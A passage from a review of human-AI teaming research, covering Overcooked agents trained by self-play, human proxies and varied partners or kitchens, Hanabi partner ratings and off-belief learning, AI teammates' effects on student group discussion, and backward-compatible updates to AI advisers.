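The researchers first paired all three agents with the human proxy they had kept for testing. The self-play and population agents scored extremely well with their usual partners and far worse with the proxy, partly because the proxy was a weaker player than they were. To estimate the best possible score with the test proxy, the researchers trained another agent directly with it. The self-play and population agents fell well short of that score and struggled even to match a program that only imitated people. The third agent, which had been trained with a human proxy, came much closer to the estimated best score.

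The self-play agents had become very specialised. Asymmetric Advantages has two pots, but the self-play agent used only the top one. When its partner filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting indefinitely for soup. In Coordination Ring, where the players walk around a loop, the self-play and population agents usually relied on all players moving in one direction for a given part of the job. If a person came from the other direction, the two kept colliding until the person gave way.

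The researchers then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one kind of agent. Teams with the proxy-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and, in the other two, roughly matched the better of the self-play and population agents' teams. Overall, the type of agent had a statistically significant effect on the score (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < 0.01), and the proxy-trained agent beat both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, people scored higher with the proxy-trained agent than pairs of people had scored together.

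The lead over self-play isn't very secure, however. Participants knew that their partner was an AI, and many seemed more interested in testing it, by watching it or getting in its way, than in making soup. The researchers identified these games by inspection and excluded them. With the games included, the proxy-trained agent still beat the population agent, but its lead over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

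### Why the gap was smaller with people

Carroll and colleagues think the gap was smaller than in simulation because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup to the serving area by the same route, even if someone was standing in the way. People could learn this and move, but the human proxy couldn't. Adapting helped less with the proxy-trained agent, which was already more flexible and so had fewer habits to work around. That agent also couldn't take advantage of a partner who was learning, because its training partner never learned.

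The simulated results may also differ from the results with people for more mundane reasons. The training proxy and the test proxy were the same kind of network, built from the same pool of players, so they probably resembled each other more than either resembled a new person. That would have inflated the proxy-trained agent's scores in simulation. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the training proxy was a very poor model of people, and the agent that relied on it had less of an advantage there. Finally, the researchers improved their training settings after the user study and reran only the simulations, so the two sets of results come from slightly different agents.

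In the same paper, planning programs did badly when their model of their partner was wrong. The researchers tested these programs, which calculate good moves instead of learning them, in two of the kitchens. One planner worked out a near-optimal plan for both players, made its own first move, and planned again based on what its partner did. It did badly with the human proxy, largely because its plans relied on the proxy moving with perfect efficiency. A planner with an exact model of the human proxy did well, but one that used the training proxy as its model got stuck in loops.

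This happened because the researchers removed all randomness from the players to keep the calculations manageable. If the planner predicts that its partner will step aside and the partner doesn't, the kitchen stays the same, so both repeat their choices and can stay stuck for the rest of the game. The proxy-trained agent had an equally imperfect model of its test partner, but it had practised with a proxy that sometimes acted at random. The planner's failure is therefore stronger evidence against combining a wrong model with completely predictable behaviour than against wrong models in general.

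The result could also mean that the proxy-trained agent benefited from its erratic partner's varied behavior, not from the partner's resemblance to people. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the agent trained in a population should also have benefited from variety but didn't. However, that population had only three agents, which offered little variety. Carroll and colleagues also accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance, and they suggested training one self-play agent for arbitrary kitchens. Other researchers have since tried many more partners and kitchens.

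### Many partners and no human data

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced a method called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 self-play agents separately so that each could develop its own way of playing. They kept three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from when it reached half its final score, and one from the end of training. They then froze all 96 versions and trained a new agent to score as highly as possible with them. Since these partners couldn't learn, the new agent had to adapt to them.

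The researchers compared it with a self-play agent, an agent from a population of 32, and an agent trained with a human proxy. They recruited 114 people, each of whom played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. People delivered more soup with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of the others (p < 0.001 for each comparison). The proxy-trained agent again beat the self-play agent, so that part of the 2019 result held up with more people and a different learning algorithm. But the proxy-trained agent did no better than the one from the population of 32, which, like the Fictitious Co-Play agent, was trained without human data.

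The unfinished partners were essential to the method. The figures below are average deliveries per game with simulated partners.

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with finished versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Removing the unfinished versions also clearly reduced deliveries with people. The number of partners mattered less. With four self-play agents instead of 32, but still three versions of each, there were 8.4 deliveries per game with the human proxy. With 128 agents, there were 10.8.

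So to work well with people, agents mainly needed experience with partners who play badly. Expert agents rarely stand still, but people in this experiment stood still most of the time, perhaps because they were thinking or reacting slowly. An agent trained only with experts has no experience of such a partner. The Fictitious Co-Play agent was also less rigid than the others. In kitchens with two pots, it used one pot about 55% of the time and the other about 45%, much as people did, while the other agents strongly preferred one.

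This method falls between a task-only and an operator-aware objective, as defined earlier. The agent learns nothing specific about people, but its developers assume that its partner may be unskilled and have unfamiliar habits. Training under that assumption was enough for the agent to outperform one trained on recordings of real players.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the proxy-trained agent, though. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen and split them between two proxies. The proxy-trained agent therefore trained with one partner based on very little data, while the other agent trained with 96 partners. A varied group of human proxies might have done better. The researchers suggest combining varied partners with human-like ones.

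Their self-play agent had learned to play in all five kitchens, unlike Carroll and colleagues' agents, which each learned only one. It still had the lowest score with people, so practising in five kitchens isn't enough to make self-play work.

### Many kitchens and one partner

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only with itself, but in many different kitchens. A generator took the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, placed the pots, onions, dishes and serving areas at random, and rotated the result. It could produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens. The researchers excluded the five standard kitchens from training, so the test would pair the agent with a new partner in a new kitchen.

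The researchers use a simpler game to illustrate why training in new kitchens might prepare an agent for new partners. Two agents must move to different target squares. If the targets never move, self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down", which is as arbitrary as the robots' choice of left or right. If the starting positions and targets change every game, that rule is no longer reliable, and the agent has an incentive to respond to where its partner is heading. Agents trained this way scored 0.931 with partners from other training runs on a layout that none of them had seen, where perfect coordination would have scored 0.955.

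The researchers then had 80 people play in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, which they considered the hardest of the standard kitchens. Unlike its rivals, the many-kitchen agent hadn't trained in the kitchen where it was tested. It still scored higher with people than the single-kitchen self-play agent and the Fictitious Co-Play agent, and its lead over Fictitious Co-Play was statistically significant (p < 0.001). It also collided with people less than any other agent did.

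The many-kitchen agent trained only with itself, using no human data or human proxy. The single-kitchen agent also learned by self-play, but in far fewer kitchens, and it was a worse partner for people. This is strong evidence against the idea that self-play fails because it ignores people.

The highest-scoring partner, however, was an agent trained by a method called E3T, which also uses self-play but adds random moves to one partner's behaviour and trains a network to predict what the partner will do next. The E3T agent had the advantage of knowing the kitchen. To reduce that advantage, the researchers gave copies of the many-kitchen agent extra practice in the test kitchens, but these copies still scored lower than the E3T agent. Familiarity with the kitchen therefore probably does not fully explain E3T's higher score, and explicitly preparing for an unpredictable partner may help even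 in self-play.

Jha and colleagues suggest that their agent also scored lower because it tended to get out of people's way and adapt to what they were doing. If a person has a poor strategy, an agent that goes along with it will deliver fewer soups than one that insists on a better plan. This lowers the score in Overcooked, but an employer would have to decide whether it is a defect.

### Varying partners and kitchens together

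Agents trained by self-play in many environments can still learn habits that new partners don't share. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a game with two goals, where two agents must stand on the same goal. An agent trained across many goal positions coped well with new positions, but its score fell when it had a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent that had also trained with varied partners.

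To train that second kind of agent for Overcooked, the researchers first trained six partners by self-play across generated kitchens and saved each at an early, middle and late stage. These partners had noticeably different habits. In one situation in Coordination Ring, for example, some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. The researchers then trained a new agent with the frozen partners across many kitchens. It also had to predict the game's state one step later, which is difficult without anticipating what the partner will do.

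Seventy-three people played with this agent and five others in two kitchens, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It scored significantly higher than the other five, including Fictitious Co-Play and the many-kitchen self-play agent, although it had never trained in either kitchen. Its advantage over many-kitchen self-play suggests that training in varied kitchens doesn't fully replace training with varied partners.

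But the new agent differed from the many-kitchen agent in both its partners and its prediction task, and the experiment with people didn't separate their effects. With simulated partners, removing the prediction task clearly lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues also note that the earlier team had little success combining varied partners and kitchens using standard models. Varied partners may therefore help only if an agent can work out which kind of partner it has.

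This agent apparently learned to estimate its partner's skill. The researchers could tell from its internal state how far its partner had progressed in training, and their estimate became more accurate as the game went on. When they applied the same method to games with people, the estimate loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported. The agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its simulated partner was well trained, because that partner was likely to bring another. With a less trained partner, it tended to finish filling the other pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

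An agent can therefore take its partner's skill into account without having trained on human data. The experiment can't show how much better this agent is than one trained by ordinary self-play in a single kitchen, because none of the participants played with that kind of agent.

### Speed and strategy

An agent with a good strategy may still be too fast for its partner. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this at Carnegie Mellon University in *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task* by running one self-play agent at two speeds, with the same strategy. In the first study, the agent took one action per frame, as it had in training. In the second, it paused between actions for lengths of time sampled from games between people. After exclusions, the first study had 91 people and the second had 85, each of whom played 20 games with the agent. The researchers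 also had results from 62 pairs of people and from pairs of agents.

They measured success with a ratio:

ratio = human-AI score / max(human-human score, AI-AI score)

This ratio resembles synergy, but it compares a mixed pair with two pairs whose members are of the same kind, instead of with each member working alone. The ratio was 0.13 at full speed and 0.75 at human speed.

The ratio rose nearly sixfold at least partly because slowing the agent also lowered the AI-AI score in its denominator. At full speed, pairs of agents far outperformed pairs of people, but at human speed the two were about equal. If the AI-AI score fell by more than about 83%, the mixed pairs delivered fewer soups at human speed than at full speed, even though their ratio rose. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the speeds didn't improve the team's overall performance. It did improve how the players divided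 the work. With the fast agent, people did more of every job the researchers counted (loading onions, plating soup and delivering it) than the agent did. With the slow agent, the division was clearer, as the agent concentrated on onions and people did more of the plating and delivery.

Even at human speed, the mixed pairs scored about a quarter less than the better of the two other kinds of pair. The mismatch in speed therefore wasn't the only problem, and the agent's strategy probably contributed too. The two speeds were tested in separate studies, so differences between the groups of participants could also have affected the comparison.

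Speed is also related to narrow training. The self-play agent had only trained with partners that acted as often as it did, so a slow person was unlike any partner it had trained with, much as an unskilled partner was for Strouse and colleagues' self-play agent. Roessling and colleagues propose training agents with partners of many different speeds. Their experiment also shows that a developer can improve the division of labour by slowing an agent down, without changing its training objective.

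### What a steady score can hide

The timing experiment used software from McDonald and Gonzalez's *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026). To demonstrate the software, they trained a self-play agent in a copy of Cramped Room and had 23 people play 20 games with it. In a separate study, 18 pairs of people played 20 games together. Two copies of the agent playing together delivered about 7.5 soups per game, far more than people and the agent delivered together. The pairs of people improved steadily, but the people who played with the agent showed no statistically clear improvement.

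This result is some evidence against the view that people narrow the gap by adapting. The participants had 20 games to learn the habits of a partner that never changed, but the practice didn't measurably help. Perhaps they learned everything useful in the first game, or perhaps they could do little to work better with this agent.

Another possibility is that their improvement hardly affected the score. Suppose an agent delivers six soups per game on its own and the person adds one. If the person becomes twice as productive, the score rises only from seven to eight. The team looks competent and steady even though the two players barely cooperate. A score like this could make a self-play agent seem like a good partner when it is only good at delivering soups on its own.

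It isn't clear that this happened in Cramped Room. In the timing experiment, which used the same software and also a self-play agent, people did more of the work than the full-speed agent, and the score was low because the agent contributed too little. Carroll and colleagues found a similar problem with their proxy-trained agent, which left most of the hard work to the human proxy when the agent started on one side of Asymmetric Advantages. A flat or respectable total score therefore doesn't show which player did most of the work.

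McDonald and Gonzalez present their results as a demonstration of the software, not as a definitive psychological experiment. Their groups were small, and they recruited the people who played with the agent separately from those who played with each other.

### Two people and one agent

The experiments described so far all paired one person with one agent. In a larger team, an agent has to fit in with each person and with the way the people have arranged to work together. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested agents with two people at once, and they argue that varied training partners aren't enough for such teams.

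Their method, influence-based team steering, adds two rewards to the usual points for soup. While the researchers build a set of training teams, each agent earns a bonus for actions that make a teammate more likely to do something useful within the next few steps, which might include putting an onion where the teammate can reach it. They then train a network to recognise which of these teams a game most resembles. In the final stage, the agent earns a bonus whenever play becomes more like that of the better teams.

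The researchers compared this agent with two others trained by MEP and GAMMA, methods that rely on varied partners. Ten people played one-on-one with each agent, and another 20 played in ten teams of two people and an agent. Both groups played in three kitchens. The new agent had a statistically clear advantage over both of the others in two of the six resulting settings.

| Setting | Influence-based steering | MEP | GAMMA |
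|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, one person and one agent | 251.4 | 217.0 | 173.7 |
| Forced Coordination, two people and one agent | 479.1 | 435.1 | 423.0 |

In Pipeline, players have to pass onions along a chain before any reach the pot, so an agent that learns only from the score gets little guidance at first. A bonus for useful handovers would help most in a kitchen like that. The Forced Coordination result is more relevant to larger teams. Scores there were about 10% higher with the new agent than with MEP and 13% higher than with GAMMA. In the other four settings, the new agent showed no reliable advantage over both rivals, but with ten people or teams in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

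The game waited for everyone to choose an action before it moved on, so the agents' speed neither helped nor hurt. This makes the result easier to attribute to a difference in strategy, but it also makes the game less like work in which machines don't wait for people. The human study included no self-play agent, so it can't show how much worse a three-member team performs when an agent ignores its teammates. It does suggest that agents trained with varied partners could still get better at helping their teammates.

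### Neglect of people or narrow training

The main agents differ in the variety of their training and in whether they used human data.

| Agent | Partners in training | Kitchens in training | Human data | Outscored with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-trained | One human proxy | One or five | Yes | Self-play in one or five kitchens |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 96 frozen agents | Five | No | Self-play and proxy-trained agents |
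| Many-kitchen self-play | Itself | Vast number | No | Single-kitchen self-play, Fictitious Co-Play |
| Varied partners and kitchens | 18 frozen agents | Vast number | No | Fictitious Co-Play, many-kitchen self-play |

Narrow training explains these results better than a lack of human data does. The proxy-trained agent did not beat Fictitious Co-Play, and self-play improved when it used more kitchens. Neither result would be expected if agents failed mainly because they knew nothing about people. Narrow training also hurts performance when no person is involved. In simulated tests by Jha and colleagues, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents trained on a single kitchen scored zero when paired with other agents in 100 new kitchens. These agents failed at the task itself, which a developer could discover without recruiting human participants.

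The agent trained with varied partners still outscored many-kitchen self-play, as did E3T, at least in kitchens it had trained in. Both had to predict what would happen next, including what their partner would do. A developer who trains an agent in many kitchens but ignores its partner would therefore probably lose some performance, though much less than the original comparison between self-play and a human proxy implied.

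No experiment here trained an agent in a vast number of kitchens with a varied set of human proxies, so it is unknown whether human data would add anything once training is broad enough. It might not add much in Overcooked, because both players know exactly what a soup is worth and most of the difficulty is in moving around each other. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method could produce poor partners if the reward doesn't match how people approach a task. Human data should also matter more where partners must understand each other's signals, as in the card game Hanabi, or where people use language. Consistent with this, people in Suh and colleagues' study preferred the writing assistant that had trained with a simulator built from real users' messages.

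## Teammates' ratings and communication within teams

In Overcooked, both players can see the whole kitchen. In the card game Hanabi, players can't see their own cards and depend on a partner's hints, so a pair does well only if both interpret the hints the same way. Researchers have asked Hanabi players to rate their AI partners, and the ratings often don't match the scores.

### Hanabi and its hints

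The two-player version uses 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for every card they place, up to 25. Each player holds five cards and sees only the partner's. On each turn a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one number. Discarding a card or completing a pile returns a token, and the third wrongly played card ends the game.

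Hints are scarce. Identifying a card takes two hints, one for colour and one for number, although one hint can cover several cards. A team that wants a perfect score can discard at most 17 cards before the deck runs out, so it has no more than 30 hints to place 25 cards. Good pairs save hints by agreeing on conventions that give a hint extra meaning.

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a player who is told that a card is green. If the two players have agreed to reveal a colour only when the card is playable, "green" also means "play this". Without that agreement, the chance that the card is playable at the start of the game is about 30%, because only 1s are playable then and three of the ten green cards are 1s. An agent that assumes the agreement when its partner was only stating the colour would therefore be wrong about 70% of the time.

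The conventions that self-play agents develop can be entirely arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that tells the partner to play the leftmost card. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), learned agents paired from separate training runs scored only slightly above zero.

Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, makes many such conventions useless. The agent trains with a copy of itself for which the colours are relabelled at random, so "blue" can't have a private meaning. Some conventions still work despite the relabelling. For example, a few Other-Play agents use a hint of any colour to tell the partner to discard the fifth card.

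A small experiment with people in 2020 compared Other-Play with self-play in Hanabi. Both agents scored about 24 with copies of themselves, but people averaged 15.8 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent. For comparison, pairs of people on one Hanabi website average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). The gap between the two agents' scores with people is good evidence that the partner model matters in Hanabi, although each person played only one game with each agent and the experiment used two shuffles of the deck.

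### A partner that scores well and is disliked

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) tested whether people would also like playing with an Other-Play agent. They compared it with SmartBot, a hand-written program that follows common human conventions. After a practice game, 29 people played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which, and rated the agents on seven-point scales.

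The scores with the two agents did not differ significantly (p = 0.709), though the study had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference. But participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and thought it was the better Hanabi player.

Even people who did very well with the Other-Play agent disliked it. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with it, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Their total scores over three games were:

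| Participant | With Other-Play | With SmartBot |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 |

Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot similarly. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which is hard with an unpredictable partner. This could be a problem for real systems, since experts are often the first to use them.

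The comparison doesn't isolate the training objective, because one agent learned to play while the other followed rules written by people. The Other-Play agent also wasn't trained on a task-only objective. Its developers designed it to play with unfamiliar partners, but assumed that those partners would have been trained for the same purpose. Human players haven't been trained that way, and they usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss the game afterwards.

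### Ratings from 241 players

In a much larger follow-up, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played four games with one agent and four with another. Only the last three games with each agent counted. The eight agents were the rule-based programs SmartBot and HolmesBot, a program that moved at random, an Other-Play agent, an agent trained for varied partners with a method called Any-Play, and three agents trained by off-belief learning.

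After each set of games, participants rated eight statements from 1 to 7. The researchers calculated a teamwork rating by adding up the answers to six of them, which covered teamwork, trust, predictability, whether each player understood the other's intentions, and how well the team would do in future. To motivate participants, the researchers paid them an extra dollar for each point of their average score.

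The score a person reached with an agent only weakly predicted the rating they gave it. The correlation was 0.35 across all eight agents and 0.20 without the random agent, so the score explained only about 4% of the variation in ratings among the other seven. The correlation is weak partly because the score from three games also depends on the cards and the person's own skill.

An agent's score with unrelated AI partners, called its cross-play score, was also a poor guide to how people rated it as a teammate. The Other-Play and Any-Play agents had the highest cross-play scores of the eight agents, at 16.4 and 16.1 points, yet people gave both low ratings. When the random agent was excluded, cross-play scores had no significant correlation with teamwork ratings (r = 0.05). A developer who chose an agent by its cross-play score could easily choose one that people dislike.

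Players objected to moves that looked irrational, using a button the researchers gave them to flag a partner's move when it seemed questionable. In 43% of the cases where players pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent already had enough information to know that the card was unplayable. In 13% of the cases where they pressed it after a discard, the agent should have known that the discarded card was playable.

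Siu and colleagues estimate that a rise of one percentage point in such discards goes with a drop in ratings of about a quarter of the scale. That estimate is shaky because none of the serious agents made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of moves, so a full percentage point is beyond anything the researchers observed. The correlation also rests on only seven agents, however many people rated them, because the researchers measured error rates in games between AIs, which gives one figure per agent. The other mistake, playing cards known to be unplayable, did not significantly predict ratings once the random agent was removed.

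The follow-up also complicates the 2021 result, because SmartBot and the Other-Play agent received similar teamwork ratings, though the paper presents this as consistent with the earlier study. The difference may be due to who took part. The first study's participants were mostly experienced players, and its novices rated the two agents about equally. The second study recruited mainly from a general pool of volunteers.

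The agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people's dislike of the learned agent in 2021 did not extend to learned agents in general.

### How off-belief learning works

A self-play agent reads its partner's past moves as the moves of a copy of itself, and this is how a hint can acquire a private meaning. Hu and colleagues separate the agent's assumption about the past from its assumption about the future. At every step, the agent assumes that a fixed policy, π₀, made all the moves so far, and that everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from now on. (A policy is a rule for choosing moves.) It values a move *a* as

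*Q*(*a*) = average of [points from *a* + later points if everyone follows π₁]

where the average is over the hidden cards, weighted by how likely they would be if π₀ had made the past moves.

At the first level, π₀ moves at random. A random player's choice of hint reveals nothing about the player's intentions, so the agent takes hints literally and reads "green" as meaning only green. But the agent expects its partner to play sensibly from now on, so it learns to give facts that the partner can use. An agent trained only to play with a random partner wouldn't learn to do this, because that partner would ignore its hints.

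The second level uses the first-level policy as its new π₀. The agent now assumes that its partner's earlier moves were sensible given the facts. If the partner passed up an apparently good move, the agent infers that the partner probably saw a reason to avoid it. Further levels repeat the process.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁ if the amount of randomness in the agent's choices is fixed. Separate training runs should therefore produce compatible agents. This largely held in Siu and colleagues' tests, where the first-level agent scored 21.3 points with itself and 21.2 with agents from other runs, and the fourth-level agent scored 24.2 and 23.9.

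Off-belief learning uses no recordings of people. It trains an agent to assume that its partner states facts and acts sensibly on them, which is closer to how a stranger plays than the assumption that the partner shares its private code. Its good ratings fit the evidence from Overcooked that an agent can become a better partner without human data, but the ratings alone don't show how many points a team gains from this training.

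### An AI member and the people around it

In larger teams, an AI can also affect how people treat each other. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) found in two randomized experiments that exposure to an AI changed people's shared language, what they paid attention to and how close-knit the group was. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that teams with an AI member communicated less often and more briefly than all-human teams, which the researchers think may have contributed to their lower performance.

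*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine published in July 2026, measured this in 33 student groups. Sixteen groups had two students and an AI, and 17 had three students. Each group had an 18-minute text chat about a moral dilemma involving a mountain rescue. The AI was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with a fixed personality and very short replies.

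The AI talked more than anyone else but contributed the least new information. Students in groups with the AI responded to one another less than students in all-human groups did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and lower status. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued students felt. The change appeared almost immediately.

The study did not vary the AI's objective, so it can't show that a task-only objective caused any of this. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, points out other limits. Groups with the AI had one fewer person, which alone changes a conversation. The researchers observed but did not control how much the AI dominated, so they can't show that its dominance made students feel less valued. They also had no strong measure of the quality of the groups' decisions, and students could have felt worse but decided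 equally well.

A later experiment by the same group did vary the AI's instructions. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) put an AI into 17 student teams for weekly sessions over five weeks and limited it to roughly 30% of the turns. In nine teams the AI questioned quick agreement, and in the other eight a more supportive version drew quiet members into the discussion. Students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session. But the teams that used it rated their own teamwork lower than the other teams did at the start, and higher by the end.

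This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few teams and the measure of working together averaged the students' own answers to three opinion questions. The researchers also revised both versions after the first session, which could have helped one more than the other. But if they had stopped after a week, the supportive version would have looked worse on both measures.

### When ratings matter for performance

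A low rating matters for the team's results if it changes what people do. Some of the Hanabi players in 2021 reported a low mental workload with the Other-Play agent, which would normally look like an advantage, because they had given up on working with it. One complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

Those players still had to finish their games, but people at work can often ignore a tool or switch it off. Suppose one assistant raises accuracy by 10 points when staff use it, but they dislike it and use it for only 40% of cases. Another raises accuracy by 6 points, and staff use it for 90%. Across all cases, the average gains are 4 and 5.4 points, so the employer should choose the second, even though the first would do better in a test that required everyone to use the assistant.

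Ratings mislead when people can't tell how much a partner contributes. In the 2021 study, players' opinions of the team's performance correlated weakly with the score (about 0.28), but their opinions of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with it. Participant 20 scored twice as many points with the agent they liked less, so a developer who selected agents by ratings would have given this person the worse partner.

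Training an agent to please people could also remove good moves that look bad. Siu and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol, which observers first took for a mistake and later recognised as the turning point of the game. In a cooperative game, a move like that might make the partner lose trust in the agent. The researchers suggest either training the agent not to make such moves or explaining them to the person beforehand. Avoiding the moves loses points whenever the person would have kept cooperating anyway. Explaining them could keep both the points and the trust, if the person has time to take the explanation in.

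People could not drop a partner in either Hanabi study. An experiment could let some people choose which agent to keep after a few games, assign agents to others at random, and compare the two groups' scores.

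## Experiments with people who decide on AI advice

Much of the research on how people use AI advice adds explanations or confidence scores without changing the AI. A few researchers have changed the AI itself, and their experiments come closest to testing whether objectives that ignore human operators make teams perform worse.

### An update that brings new errors

People who use an AI for long enough learn where it tends to go wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied what happens when an update makes that knowledge out of date. A workshop version of the study, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will soon be back in hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. Then the developer installs a new model that is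 98% accurate but makes its errors on the elderly. If she used to catch four of the old model's five errors per 100 patients and now accepts both of the new model's errors, her wrong decisions rise from one to two per 100 patients.

The researchers tested this with a game in which online workers decided whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. The correct answers were random, so nobody could become good at the task itself, but players could learn when Marvin was wrong. For example, it might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a correct answer and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one.

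Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 objects and 85% of the time for the next 75. For one group of players, it kept the same pattern of errors. For a second group, the update was compatible, meaning that it introduced no new errors. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third group, Marvin began to fail on objects that it had previously got right. Compatible updates raised the team's score. After the incompatible update, players did worse than they would have done if Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

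The payoffs made this result likely. A player who knew Marvin's errors perfectly would earn $2.40 from 75 objects at 80% accuracy and $2.55 at 85%, so the update was worth at most 15 cents. Accepting one unexpected error cost 16 cents. Bansal and colleagues chose the heavy penalty to imitate high-stakes work, and the result is most relevant to jobs where an error does much more harm than a correct decision does good. The same update might have helped if the penalty had been smaller.

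Players also found out after each object whether they had been right. A doctor predicting whether a patient will return to hospital has to wait weeks to find out. She might never have learned the old model's weaknesses well enough for the update to disrupt anything, or she might take far longer than the players did to notice the new model's weaknesses.

### Measuring compatibility and training for it

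The compatibility score of an update is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

*C* = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right)

Suppose the old model is right in 80 cases out of 100 and the new one in 85. If the new model is right in 78 of the 80 cases the old one got right, its score is 0.975 and users face two new errors. If it is right in only 68 of them, its score is 0.85 and users face 12 new errors, even though its overall accuracy is still 85%.

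Ordinary retraining with log-loss gives no extra weight to the cases the old model got right. To see how much this matters, Bansal and colleagues trained one classifier on 200 examples and another on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times. In the table, the ranking score (the area under the ROC curve) measures how well a classifier ranks cases by risk.

| Classifier | Data | Ranking score, old → new | Compatibility |
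|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Linear | Credit risk | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Linear | Hospital deaths | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Network | Reoffending | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Network | Credit risk | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Network | Hospital deaths | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

The lowest score means that the new classifier got 60% of the old one's correct answers wrong. This update may not have made the AI more accurate. If the old classifier was right in more than 62.5% of cases, the new errors would outnumber all the old ones, so the new classifier would be less accurate even if it fixed every old error. The new classifier ranked patients better, but a better ranking doesn't guarantee more correct yes-or-no answers. An update from 200 examples to 5,000 is also larger than most users are likely to experience.

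The researchers' remedy is to add a penalty, which they call dissonance, to the usual loss:

*L*꜀ = *L* + λ꜀ × *D*

*D* equals the ordinary loss *L* in cases that the old model got right, and zero in all others. With λ꜀ = 1, a new error therefore counts twice as much in training as an error that the old model also made. The researchers also tried two alternatives. One trains the new model to imitate the old model's confidence in all cases, which copies its mistakes too. The other trains it to do so only in cases that the old model got right.

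As the researchers increased λ꜀, compatibility at first rose with little loss of performance. Beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced performance substantially. A developer could therefore avoid some, but not all, new errors with almost no loss of performance.

This objective accounts for the operator using only the old model's answers, so it doesn't depend on predicting how a particular person behaves. However, it also protects correct answers that nobody relied on. If the doctor always checked the AI's advice on young patients, new errors there would do no harm, and the penalty would sacrifice accuracy to prevent them. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve the trade-off by fitting the penalty to each user. In one of its tests, the same version improved the result by 71.9% for one user and worsened it by 20.7% for another.

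Together, the game and the retraining experiments make it plausible that the penalty would help users, but neither tested whether it does. The game involved people, but the researchers specified Marvin's errors directly instead of training a model. The retraining experiments used real data, but nobody made decisions with the resulting classifiers.

### Missing little or raising few false alarms

In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) gave professionals two working AI systems that made different kinds of error. The professionals had to draw a box around every face in a video so that software could blur the faces. A single missed face can reveal someone's identity, so recall (the share of real faces that have a box) matters more than precision (the share of boxes that contain a face).

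Developers often rank such systems by F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

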